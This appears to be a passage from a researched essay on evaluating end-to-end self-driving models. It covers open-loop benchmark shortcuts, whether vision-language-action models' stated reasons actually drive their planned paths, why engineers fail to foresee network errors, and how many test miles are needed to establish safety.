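Another common test compares a model's planned path with the one the human driver took over the next three seconds, using nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that received only the car's speed, acceleration and heading, plus a driving command. They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two leading models that use cameras.

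| Planner | Average distance from human's path | Planned paths that hit an obstacle | Planned paths that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD, no direct own-motion input | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

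A planner without any view of the road matched the leading models on the two usual measures, distance from the recorded path and collisions with obstacles. The car drives straight ahead in 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data, so its current motion predicts its next three seconds very well. De Haan and colleagues had described this kind of causal confusion in policies learned by imitation. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, its perception failed completely but its planned paths hardly got worse. Setting its speed input to 100 metres per second made the paths absurd.

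An average distance also gives very little weight to rare emergencies. Suppose a car at 10 metres per second should brake at 3 m/s² for a pedestrian, but a planner without cameras keeps the same speed. After three seconds, its planned position is off by 13.5 metres. If this happens in one scene in 1,000, it adds only 1.35 centimetres to the average error at three seconds.

Li and colleagues introduced the kerb measure to capture some of what the usual scores miss. Ego-MLP's paths hit a kerb almost twice as often as those of UniAD given the same kind of motion data. A good nuScenes score cannot rule out that UniAD or VAD would ignore a pedestrian on the road, though the experiment doesn't prove that they would. Tang and colleagues describe a related danger in *CausalVAD*. If most of the braking in the training data happens at junctions, a network may learn to slow down at any junction, even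 an empty one, and react late to a braking car elsewhere.

### Models that state their reasons

A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end model built on a language model. *Alpamayo-R1* converts camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The model then writes a short reason, such as "move left because a stopped truck blocks the right side", and produces a coded path. A separate decoder, which also takes the written reason as an input, turns the coded path into 64 points, ten for each second of driving.

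NVIDIA expects such reasons to help people understand the car's decisions and to let other software check them while the car is driving. The reasons could also help engineers investigate a crash. If a robotaxi entered a closed lane and its log listed merging traffic but no cones, engineers would have a good idea where to start looking. Many of the causes in the recall reports remain unknown partly because outsiders have no such record.

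The reasons also seem to improve the driving. NVIDIA's model was up to 12 per cent more accurate in difficult cases than a version that only planned paths. In simulation, it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters.

Better driving does not show that a model's stated reasons are true. Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the result, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the network chose its action. On 200 driving scenes, they compared NVIDIA's model before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned better paths even where its stated reasons were unchanged or worse.

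In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several models with different inputs removed. Planning scores fell sharply without the text describing the car's motion and route, but barely changed when the models learned to plan without stating reasons. One model with neither cameras nor reasoning matched or beat a version that had both, so language-model planners still relied on the own-motion shortcut seen in earlier planners.

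### CausalDriveBench

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested whether driving models can identify the objects that matter to the car's behaviour. In one of their examples, the car approaches a green light, a pedestrian stands beside the crossing and a parked vehicle is visible on the right. The benchmark gives each object one of three labels:

- **Active:** removing the object during the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. The green light is active because the car is proceeding on account of it.
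- **Dormant:** the object has no effect now, but a single physically possible change within half a second could give it one. The pedestrian could step into the road.
- **Distractor:** the object is visible but has no plausible way of affecting the car at present, like the parked vehicle.

The benchmark contains 7,285 questions about scenes from nuScenes. Some ask which objects are causes or which things occur together. Others ask what the car would do if the light turned red, or whether it would still have driven on if the light had been red. Nearly half of the questions concern distractors. A language model drafted a description of each scene, and people reviewed every draft and corrected 46 per cent of them. In a later check of 365 questions, an independent reviewer disagreed with three of the answers.

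The benchmark also supplies an alternative path for 1,000 of the changed situations. A language model, not a human driver, proposed the points along each path, and conventional software checked them for collisions and for leaving the road.

Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose vision-language models, each with roughly 8 billion weights. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, scored highest at 70.6 per cent. The best driving model, ImpromptuVLA, scored 69.3 per cent. Four driving models scored below the 45.8 per cent expected from random guessing. The scoring program counted answers it could not read as wrong, so the low scores do not measure causal understanding alone. Orion got every multiple-choice question wrong, probably because of its answer format.

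Four of the driving models could be compared with a general-purpose model from the same family as the one their developers had started from.

| General-purpose model | Correct | Driving model | Correct | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | OpenREAD | 63.8% | 2.3 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 62.9% | RecogDrive | 54.3% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 11.2 |
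| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6% | Alpamayo-1.5 | 36.9% | 33.7 |

Training for driving lowered the score in every pair, but by very different amounts. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in training explain the differences. OpenREAD was rewarded separately for correct answers and good paths, while Alpamayo was rewarded for agreement between its reasons and paths, which may have tied its reasoning to ordinary driving. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it rests on three models, and nobody has retrained one with a different reward. The RecogDrive comparison is also inexact, because its developers started from an earlier version of InternVL.

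Driving models scored on average 6.8 points higher on active objects than on distractors, while the general-purpose models scored 6.5 points lower. The driving models apparently tended to treat a visible but irrelevant object as a cause, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

### Right answers and right paths

Across the 13 models, Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of questions a model answered correctly and the error of its planned path in the original scene (r = −0.1). UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but ranked seventh on the questions. Cosmos-Reason-2 ranked first on the questions and fifth on path accuracy.

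With only thirteen models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5, so a moderate link between the two scores can't be ruled out. The paths also came from nuScenes, where a planner can do well without any view of the road, so even a model with the ability to reason about causes would not need it to produce accurate paths. The result still shows that neither score can substitute for the other.

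The alternative paths should have been a more direct test. UniDrive-VLA's average error rose to 2.90 metres when the question changed the present situation. Orion planned almost the same path as before in 98.7 per cent of cases. WiseAD did best, changing its path appropriately in 48.7 per cent of cases.

These failures are less alarming than they look, because the tests described the change to the models only in text. For example, the light might be red in a question's hypothetical scenario but still green in the camera images. In a real car, a planner should rely on the cameras over a sentence that contradicts them. A fairer test would change the images, or change the model's own reasons and measure the effect on the path.

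Chembu and colleagues replaced the reasons given by four models, but only in one scene, in which the car accelerated through a green light. They inserted five false reasons, including a red light that required emergency braking and an instruction to turn left. Alpamayo-1.5 planned the same path each time. OpenREAD's path changed only when the researchers hid the camera images. One scene can show that a model's reasons sometimes have no influence on its planned path, but not how often this happens.

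Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran a much larger test of this kind. They edited the reasons of four driving models in hundreds of scenes, for example by changing "left" to "right". Any edit might disturb a language model, so they also reworded each reason without changing its meaning and subtracted that effect:

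effect of meaning = path change after altering the meaning − path change after rewording

For Alpamayo-1.5, reversing the stated decision moved the path an average of 0.64 metres more than rewording it did, so its reasons had some influence, contrary to what the single scene suggested. Blanking the cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres, about five times as much. AutoVLA and ORION responded more strongly when the researchers deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler than when they changed its meaning.

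The sentence's small effect on the path is not dangerous in itself, because a car should rely more on its cameras, but it makes the sentence a poor explanation of the path. Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited reasons with the paths that followed. When AutoVLA's sentence gave a direction, left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one collection. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its sentence in only 71 of 155, which is no better than a coin toss.

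The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo-1.5, whose reasons often describe a slight move within the lane. On a road that bends right, a car can move slightly left in its lane and still end up to the right of its initial heading. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended about seven metres apart, so they were probably mostly turns, for which the measure works well.

Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from the camera images. The models stopped mentioning a removed object, so the reasons they gave depended on the images. But the new path did not always match the new reason. In those cases, an investigator relying on the log would have an accurate description of the scene but a false explanation of the manoeuvre.

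### Caution that resembles understanding

Some developers train models to consider what would have happened without a given hazard. Oh and Lee (2026) examined this method in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*. They trained five open vision-language models on accident videos, with and without this reasoning step, and had them choose whether to stop, slow down or keep speed.

The reasoning step generally made the models more cautious. With it, Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly chose to stop in 46 per cent of the relevant cases, up from 22 per cent. But in ordinary videos without an accident, it chose to stop or slow down 69 per cent of the time, up from 25 per cent.

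Oh and Lee hid different parts of the videos to test whether the models had recognised the hazards. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause of the accident was hidden. Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision about half the time, whether the researchers hid the cause, an irrelevant object or part of the background. The reasoning step had changed how often the model braked, but it had not made the braking depend on the hazard.

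The same kind of training can improve a model's nuScenes score by making the model less likely to turn, even when it should. In a separate comparison on ordinary driving, a model trained with the reasoning step planned a sideways movement of at least 0.3 metres in 3.1 per cent of scenes, compared with 8.9 per cent for a model without it. It also moved sideways less often when the human driver had turned. Because most of the recorded driving is straight, turning too rarely can still reduce the average error.

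### Larger models and evidence from the road

Developers can reply that these experiments use small models, and that the models in commercial cars may be larger and trained on far more driving data. Companies rarely publish the size of the networks in their cars, so outsiders can't check whether they are larger. Size does help to some extent, as NVIDIA's model improved steadily when the company enlarged it from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. But a car's computer must produce a new path several times a second, which limits how large the model can be.

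*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger general-purpose models on 6,650 questions about objects, scenes and driving decisions. A version of Qwen with 7 billion weights averaged 50.0 per cent, one with 72 billion averaged 57.3 per cent, and GPT-4.1 averaged 64.8 per cent. The larger Qwen was steadier, but its scores for recognising objects and scenes were still only weakly related to its scores for decisions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

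The reply is therefore more convincing for wrong answers than for reasons that do not match the path. OpenREAD and UniDrive-VLA started from the same model at the same size, yet one lost 2.3 points and the other 11.2, so the training method matters too. To improve the match between reason and path directly, Foutter and colleagues trained a second network to check whether the description fits the scene, the reason fits the description, and the planned path fits the reason. Training the driving model with those scores as a reward made it 1.6 times as responsive to rare artificial scenes as a leading alternative.

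Even this check cannot prove that the stated reason produced the path. As Foutter and colleagues point out, a network could choose a path some other way and write an explanation that matches it. The reward also depends on another learned component, which may miss kinds of mismatch that were absent from its training data.

There is much less evidence from the road. NVIDIA reports that *Alpamayo-R1* drove a car in city traffic and took 99 milliseconds to produce a path. This shows that such a model can run fast enough, but a successful demonstration is little evidence about rare errors. Tesla's record includes corrections by human drivers, and a separate layer checks each path in Waymo's driverless cars. Neither company's mileage shows how safely a single network would drive alone, or whether the reasons it gave would be the real ones.

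## Why experts did not predict these failures

A driving model's written reasons do not reliably show how it chose a path, so engineers still have to anticipate its failures themselves. They have often failed to do so, and there are four possible explanations. People may expect tasks that are hard for people to be hard for machines. Networks may fail on different images than people do, which would make human experience a poor guide. Analysts write hazard lists in words, but many of the pixel patterns a network responds to have no name. Companies may also miss or discount warnings they receive. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same failure, but they call for different remedies. For example, a better hazard list would not help a company that ignores warnings from its own test drivers.

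### Guessing where a network will fail

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, studied a network that answers questions about photographs. They showed each of 280 online workers 100 photographs paired with a single question, such as what colour the umbrella was. Some workers predicted whether the network would answer correctly, while others predicted its exact answer from 1,000 possibilities.

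Workers who got no feedback predicted the network's success or failure correctly in 62.66 per cent of cases, while always guessing "correct" would have scored 58.29 per cent. A second group learned after each of the first 50 photographs whether the network had been right, and scored about 13 points higher on the other 50. Workers guessed the network's exact answer 21 per cent of the time without feedback and 51 per cent with it.

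One worker without feedback commented that the animals in the pictures were easy to see, so the robot would probably get 90 per cent of them right. The worker seems to have assumed that what is easy for a person is also easy for the network. The network often named the picture's main colour, and it called the grass blue in photographs that contained no grass. Some workers who received feedback noticed patterns like these.

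Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed some workers explanations of the network's behaviour, either its confidence scores or maps of the image regions it relied on, but these did not significantly improve the workers' predictions. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

They also made an informal comparison on a shorter version of the task, without feedback. A researcher who worked on this kind of system predicted 80 per cent of outcomes correctly. A computer vision researcher who did not work on such systems predicted 60 per cent, about the same as the lay workers. This evidence is anecdotal, since there was apparently only one researcher of each kind, but it is the only evidence here about experts. It suggests that experience with a particular kind of system matters more than general expertise.

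Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, gave 149 online participants a harder test. A network sorted pictures into baseball and other subjects, and participants predicted its answers for three blocks of 20 pictures, with feedback after each. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw the four pictures that the network treated as most similar to the one they were judging.

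| Block | Correct predictions, picture only | Correct predictions, group shown similar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| First (no similar pictures yet) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Second | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The network was right on 14 pictures in every block, so a participant who always trusted it would have scored 14. Participants gained a point on that baseline for each error they predicted correctly and lost one for each error they predicted falsely. They averaged 12.8, so they made 1.2 more false predictions of errors than correct ones per block. Even the group with similar pictures scored only slightly above 14.

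Participants who saw the similar pictures also became worse at recognising baseball themselves. Their accuracy fell from 98.9 per cent in the first block to about 93 per cent.

People also have to judge what else a system can do from a few observations. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such judgements about language models, across 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and revised their estimate. Where mistakes have serious consequences, people became overconfident about the largest models.

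The reason is that people choose where to use a model:

performance in use = sum, over all questions, of (share of use × 1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong)

Vafa and colleagues describe one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. People would use the weaker model only for arithmetic, where it is always right. They might trust the stronger one with all three subjects, and if they used it equally for each, it would be right only two thirds of the time. A company choosing an operational design domain could make the same mistake. It might assume that a car that can handle a crowded junction can also handle a coned-off lane, because the lane is easier for a person.

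All three studies recruited lay participants online, and none involved driving. They make it plausible that engineers misjudge networks in the same way, but nobody has tested this on the people who draw up hazard lists for cars.

### Easy for people, hard for networks

Misplaced expectations would do little harm if networks failed on the same images as people. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a way to check, called error consistency. It starts from the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. If their accuracies are a and b:

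chance agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two observers each label 80 of 100 images correctly. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If 15 of their 20 errors fall on the same images, both are right on 75 images and both are wrong on 15. Observed agreement is then 0.90, and error consistency is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. If they share only five errors, their accuracy is the same, but observed agreement falls to 0.70 and error consistency to about 0.06.

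Under the interpretation in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025), a value of 0.69 for two equally accurate observers is what one would get if the second copied 69 per cent of the first one's results and produced the rest independently.

The measured values look similar to the invented ones. Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.33. ResNet-50, a standard network, had an error consistency of 0.07 with people but 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the brain. AlexNet, from 2012, was at least as consistent with people as later networks were. On line drawings, a network with 18 layers and one with 121 had an error consistency of 0.79 with each other.

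Newer networks are far more accurate than older ones, but their errors are not much more like people's. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 vision models and 19 people on photographs with six artificial distortions, such as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures. The best models equalled or beat the best person, but their error consistency with people still ranged from 0 to 0.4, much as it had for older networks. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, so the results may not hold for the models of 2026.

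Low error consistency needs careful interpretation, because two observers with very different accuracies cannot score high. If a person is right on 95 per cent of images and a network on 60 per cent, they can agree on at most 65 per cent. Chance agreement is 59 per cent, so error consistency cannot exceed about 0.15, even if the network gets wrong every image that the person gets wrong. The measure is also noisy, and Klein and colleagues calculated that with 400 images the uncertainty can span about 0.2. When they reanalysed earlier results, the gap between people and machines held up, but many reported differences between networks did not.

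*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why experts did not predict these failures. It compared 13 classifiers with three sets of human labels for small pictures of animals and vehicles. The classifiers were right on 84.5 to 90 per cent of the pictures and the people on about 82 per cent. The classifiers' accuracy rose steeply with their confidence, with a slope of 1.00, while people's accuracy on the same pictures rose much less, with a slope of 0.11. People did better than the classifiers on the pictures where the classifiers had low confidence.

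Then they sorted the pictures by how long people took to label them and by how much people disagreed. This time both groups did worse on the harder pictures.

People are right to expect networks to struggle with what humans find hard, but they wrongly assume that networks will also manage whatever humans find easy. An engineer who starts from human difficulties will list fog, darkness and half-hidden signs, all of which do impair networks. The engineer will not list the moon, because drivers have no trouble with it.

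### Hazards without a name

How safety standards define "unknown" also limits hazard lists. Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the standards mostly take it to mean unknown to the analysts. They add the vehicle's and the model's points of view, and for each they separate missing knowledge from knowledge that is present but unused. Most of their examples concern pedestrians.

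| Unknown to | Knowledge is missing | Knowledge is present but unused |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Pedestrians in a kind of clothing absent from the training data | A pedestrian it detects in one frame and misses in the next |
| The vehicle | Snow in a region where its developers never prepared it for snow | A pedestrian whom the lidar detects but the cameras miss, when the software gives priority to the cameras |
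| The analysts | A reflective costume of a kind they have never come across | Differences between pedestrians that they know about but assume the model can handle |

What a network has learned and what its engineers know can have different gaps. A network that stops detecting a pedestrian for one frame has learned what pedestrians look like, but its engineers may not know this happens until they see the frame. A network can also generalise correctly to an object that no analyst thought of, so a longer list of words does not necessarily mean a safer car.

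Madala and Do propose a way to classify unknowns but present no data, though experiments illustrate some of these unknowns. An analyst's list of risks might well include "parked emergency vehicle" and "night", but hardly "detector confidence that falls in time with the flashing lights". Pomerleau's network steered by a dark triangle in the corner of the image, which he could describe only after he had looked inside the network. Some weaknesses do not yet exist when analysts write their list. D'Amour and colleagues found that even copies of the same network can have different weak points, which appear only after training.

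Even hazards that experts can name combine in too many ways to list. If a scene has ten features, such as weather, lighting and clothing, and each has five possible values, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or almost 9.8 million.

However, the lack of a name explains little about several of the robotaxi recalls, which involved hazards with ordinary names such as "flood", "closed lane" and "school bus". A Waymo engineering director had mentioned freeway construction before the service began. In San Antonio the car detected the water and drove in anyway, and the school-bus failures arose when an update interacted with an older feature. To predict these failures, analysts needed to examine how the software would respond to such hazards.

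### Warnings inside the company

In other cases somebody had the relevant information, but the company did not act on it. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) examined 48 documents about Uber's crash in Tempe, including investigators' files, company reviews and press reports. He grouped the sources of risk as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (how a company gains knowledge about its system, or fails to) and cultural.

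One of his epistemic patterns is "learning lag", in which testing produces surprises faster than the staff can study them. Uber reportedly left serious near misses unreviewed for several days, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement. According to press reports, the cars needed human intervention every one to three miles in the weeks before the crash, and the company had disbanded a team of drivers who tested them in difficult situations.

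Macrae calls another pattern "insensitivity to experience". In his example, the software did not allow for people crossing in the middle of a block, even though Uber's test drivers met them regularly. The NTSB wrote that developers should anticipate this risk when they test in cities.

Some of the causes were cultural. Uber's staff had no authority to ground the fleet over a safety concern, and some reportedly feared speaking up. Managers paid close attention to miles driven, which is a poor measure of whether the software is improving. A few days before the crash, one manager recommended driving the cars no more than necessary. Macrae generalizes this recommendation, saying that a company should drive only as much as it can learn from.

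The evidence for these patterns is uneven. The evidence about mid-block crossings comes from the official investigation, but much of the account of Uber's culture comes from journalists' sources inside the company. Macrae calls his framework provisional because he derived it from a single crash. It fits the Tempe case well, where everyone who drove the cars knew about the hazard, but there is no known evidence that the problem with the moon was similarly familiar.

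Starting from a crash also invites hindsight. Suppose engineers at a company record 1,000 concerns in a year, and two of them describe faults that later cause crashes. An investigator who works backwards from each crash will find a clear warning both times, but a manager reading the log beforehand would have had to pick those two out of 1,000 entries. We would need the logs of companies that had no crash to tell whether this company handled warnings unusually badly. Those logs may be hard to get, since Macrae lists competitive secrecy as another of his patterns.

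This defence is somewhat convincing for Cruise, because the situation its employees had dismissed as unrealistic was very rare. It is much less convincing for Uber, whose test drivers knew the hazard well.

### What people did foresee

Some of these failures had been predicted, and many later ones were new only in their details. Tesla had warned owners about bright sunlight, the European Union expected sign readers to make errors, and Pomerleau described in 1992 how a network relied on the roadside.

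But broad predictions come true easily and are little help to engineers. "The car may brake for no reason" covers both phantom braking and braking for the moon, but it does not specify which images to collect or which test to run. A fairer standard is whether somebody could have described the problem beforehand specifically enough to test for it. The failures involving pedestrians in the middle of a block and closed freeway lanes meet that standard. The moon failure probably does not, although a test for it is easy to design once somebody has mentioned it.

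The task in the guessing studies was easier than the one engineers face, because participants were shown the picture. Many people shown a photograph of a low yellow moon above a dark road might well suspect a problem, but an engineer starting from a blank list has to think of that scene first.

The baseball study gives this idea some support. Participants could comment on each picture before they learned the network's answer. In the second and third blocks, they commented 72 per cent of the time when the network would wrongly label a picture as baseball, compared with 52 to 63 per cent for the other kinds of result. Glasgow and colleagues think these pictures may have prompted participants to reflect on how the network worked. Something about the pictures apparently stood out, even though participants often failed to predict the network's answer. Developers could show reviewers a wide range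 of real scenes, ask where the network will fail, and tell them the answer each time.

Errors also become much easier to predict once a few have occurred. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) examines models that handle both images and language, on tasks such as telling similar species of bird apart. In 94.2 per cent of errors, the model confused two labels that it had already confused before, and the hundred most common confusions accounted for 45.5 per cent of all errors. This helps engineers who collect errors systematically. But even if they know that a model confuses two sparrows, they cannot tell from that which photograph will trigger the confusion, and somebody still has to observe it the first time.

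### Networks that predict errors

Programs trained to predict a network's errors may do so better than people, but the evidence is limited. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried several on their question-answering network. A threshold on the network's confidence was right in 60 per cent of cases, slightly less often than people who had received no feedback. A small network that received the scores for all 1,000 possible answers was right in 81 per cent, compared with about 76 per cent for people after feedback.

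That comparison gave the machine an advantage, because it had learned from a large collection of examples and used scores that the people never saw, while the people had practised on 50 photographs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues explicitly draw no conclusion about which predicts better.

Han and Zhang trained a model to predict an image classifier's errors, but did not compare it with people. On photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, with various distortions, the model scored 70.4 per cent. This score is the average of its accuracy on images that the classifier got right and its accuracy on those it got wrong, so guessing would score 50 per cent. A threshold on the classifier's own confidence scored 65.1 per cent, and the best earlier method scored 66.7 per cent.

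Predictors trained on the errors of one type of network worked almost as well on another type, as one would expect if networks share many errors. Training on extreme cases was less successful. On one image collection, a predictor trained on slightly altered images scored 74.3 per cent, while one trained on heavily altered images scored 49.7 per cent, no better than guessing.

If a predictor of errors is only 70 per cent accurate, its accuracy is far too low for a car to act on every alarm. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 1,000 images wrong, and the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time on both the misclassified images and the rest. It will catch seven of the errors and raise 297 false alarms. It could still help engineers decide which images to review, because they would see seven of the ten errors by checking 304 images instead of 1,000.

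## How much test driving can prove

Developers who cannot predict where a network will fail can still drive the car and count how often the network fails. They do not need to know how the network works, and the count includes failures caused by hazards that nobody listed. But serious crashes are rare per mile, so even a very long test drive may provide little evidence about them.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

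Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how long such a drive would have to be. Suppose a car causes deaths at an average rate of R per mile, and every mile carries the same risk. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − R, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − R)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−R × n) when R is small.

If that chance is only 5 per cent, a car with rate R would seldom produce such a clean record. Testers who have one can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below R. For any confidence C:

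e^(−R × n) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. Autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. This distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by the death rate per mile, 0.0000000109, where ln is the natural logarithm. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover it.

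A single death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Testers then have to consider the chance of at most one death, which is e^(−R × n) × (1 + R × n). This falls to 5 per cent when R × n is about 4.74. A second death raises the requirement to about 578 million miles.

Even a clean record of 275 million miles shows only that the car is probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure a car's failure rate precisely, or to show that the car is 20 per cent better than human drivers.

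| What testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that testers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With 5 billion miles, they would have only an even chance of confirming the lower death rate. Larger improvements can be confirmed in far fewer miles. If a car's true death rate were 80 per cent below the human one, a test of 578 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would have about an 87 per cent chance of confirming that the car was safer.

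Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish a car's safety by test driving alone before they release it. They imagined a test fleet of 100 cars, and robotaxi fleets have since grown far larger. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, more than the imagined fleet would cover in two years. But Waymo's cars drive that far because they carry passengers, so most of the evidence arrives after the decision to release them, when it would ideally have come before.

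The formula also treats each mile as a separate test, although cars with the same software can all fail at the same lane closure. The rate for human drivers fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved, so a self-driving car that is as safe as today's drivers may not be as safe as drivers ten years from now.

### Old miles and new software

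Miles driven with one version of the software are direct evidence only about that version. Suppose a fleet completes 275 million miles without a death, and an update then raises its true rate to 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human average. Over the next 5 million miles, the expected number of deaths is 0.5, so there is a 61 per cent chance of none. If none occurs, the combined record will be 280 million miles without a death, which looks better than the record before the update.

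Old miles can still count if engineers have a reason to limit how much worse the new version could be. If its rate is at most k times the old one, a new rate of R implies an old rate of at least R / k, and each old mile is worth 1 / k of a new one:

equivalent miles = new miles + old miles / k

For a change to the passenger's touchscreen, k may be close to 1. If engineers can justify a k of 2 for some other change, 200 million fatality-free miles driven before the change count as 100 million, and the fleet needs another 175 million to reach 275 million.

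Justifying k is difficult. Engineers can run recorded situations through both versions and compare the decisions, but this covers only the situations they have recorded. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* warns that repeated testing on a fixed set of scenarios leads to false confidence, because developers end up fitting the software to the set. Retraining a network can also change which situations it handles badly without changing its test score. Engineers could easily have assumed a small k for the prediction update that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

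Waymo's published safety comparison combines the miles from all its software releases. Waymo argues that smaller samples would give less certain results, that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that researchers also group different manufacturers' automatic emergency braking systems when they measure the technology's effect. Combining the miles is a reasonable way to judge the service's record so far, but it cannot show that the newest release is equally safe. Waymo says it checks that separately before each release.

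Waymo's fleet accumulates miles quickly enough to provide a useful check on injury crashes. At its published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet has about 11 a month. If a new release doubled that rate across the fleet, the increase would probably be noticeable within a month or two. Checking for deaths would take much longer, because the fleet would need more than 16 months on one release just to reach 275 million miles.

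### Surprises that occur only once

Test driving also lets engineers find and fix faults. How much this improves safety depends on how many kinds of fault there are. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) shows this with two imagined cars that each have one unsafe surprise per million miles.

Suppose two cars each meet a surprise once every million miles on average. In the first car, the surprises come from 100 causes, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. During a billion miles of testing, engineers see each cause about ten times, and with luck they fix them all. In the second car, there are 100,000 causes, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. The same test produces about 1,000 surprises, nearly all with different causes. If the engineers fix every cause they see, 99 per cent of the causes remain, and the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million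 miles to 1.01 million.

A risk distribution has a long tail, or heavy tail, when very many rare events together make up a large share of the risk. A long tail makes it less likely that a developer can reach safety by driving, waiting for failures and fixing each one. It does not invalidate the mileage formula, because the crash rate includes rare causes as well as common ones.

Koopman adds in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that many rare cases are combinations of ordinary things. For example, if a person is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. But if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include enough examples of each arrangement.

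The example of a car with 100,000 causes is pessimistic because it assumes that each fix removes only one. Waymo's rule of slowing down whenever a car might be in a construction zone, for example, applies to many layouts its engineers have never seen. Training a network on one strange vehicle may also help it handle others. But Koopman points out that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the known case, and cites the attempts to teach Waymo's cars to stop for school buses in Austin.

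*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) adds that a particular date, type of weather or public event can trigger the same defect many times before engineers fix it.

### Estimating the share of new surprises

A developer can use its own log of surprises to estimate which of Koopman's two cars its own resembles. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

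chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all events seen

To see why this works, suppose we remove one event from the log. Its kind will be missing from the remaining events only if that kind occurred once. The share of such events therefore indicates how often an additional event will be of a new kind.

In an invented example, two fleets each record 200 surprises in 10 million miles, or one every 50,000 miles. In fleet A, 80 of the surprises are of kinds seen only once. The chance that its next surprise will be of a new kind is about 80 / 200, or 40 per cent, so it can expect a new kind roughly every 125,000 miles. In fleet B, only four surprises are of kinds seen only once, so the chance is 2 per cent and a new kind should appear about every 2.5 million miles. Both fleets have the same rate of surprises, but fixing the known kinds would help fleet B much more.

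After a billion miles, the estimate would be about 99 per cent for Koopman's imagined car with 100,000 causes and close to zero for the one with 100.

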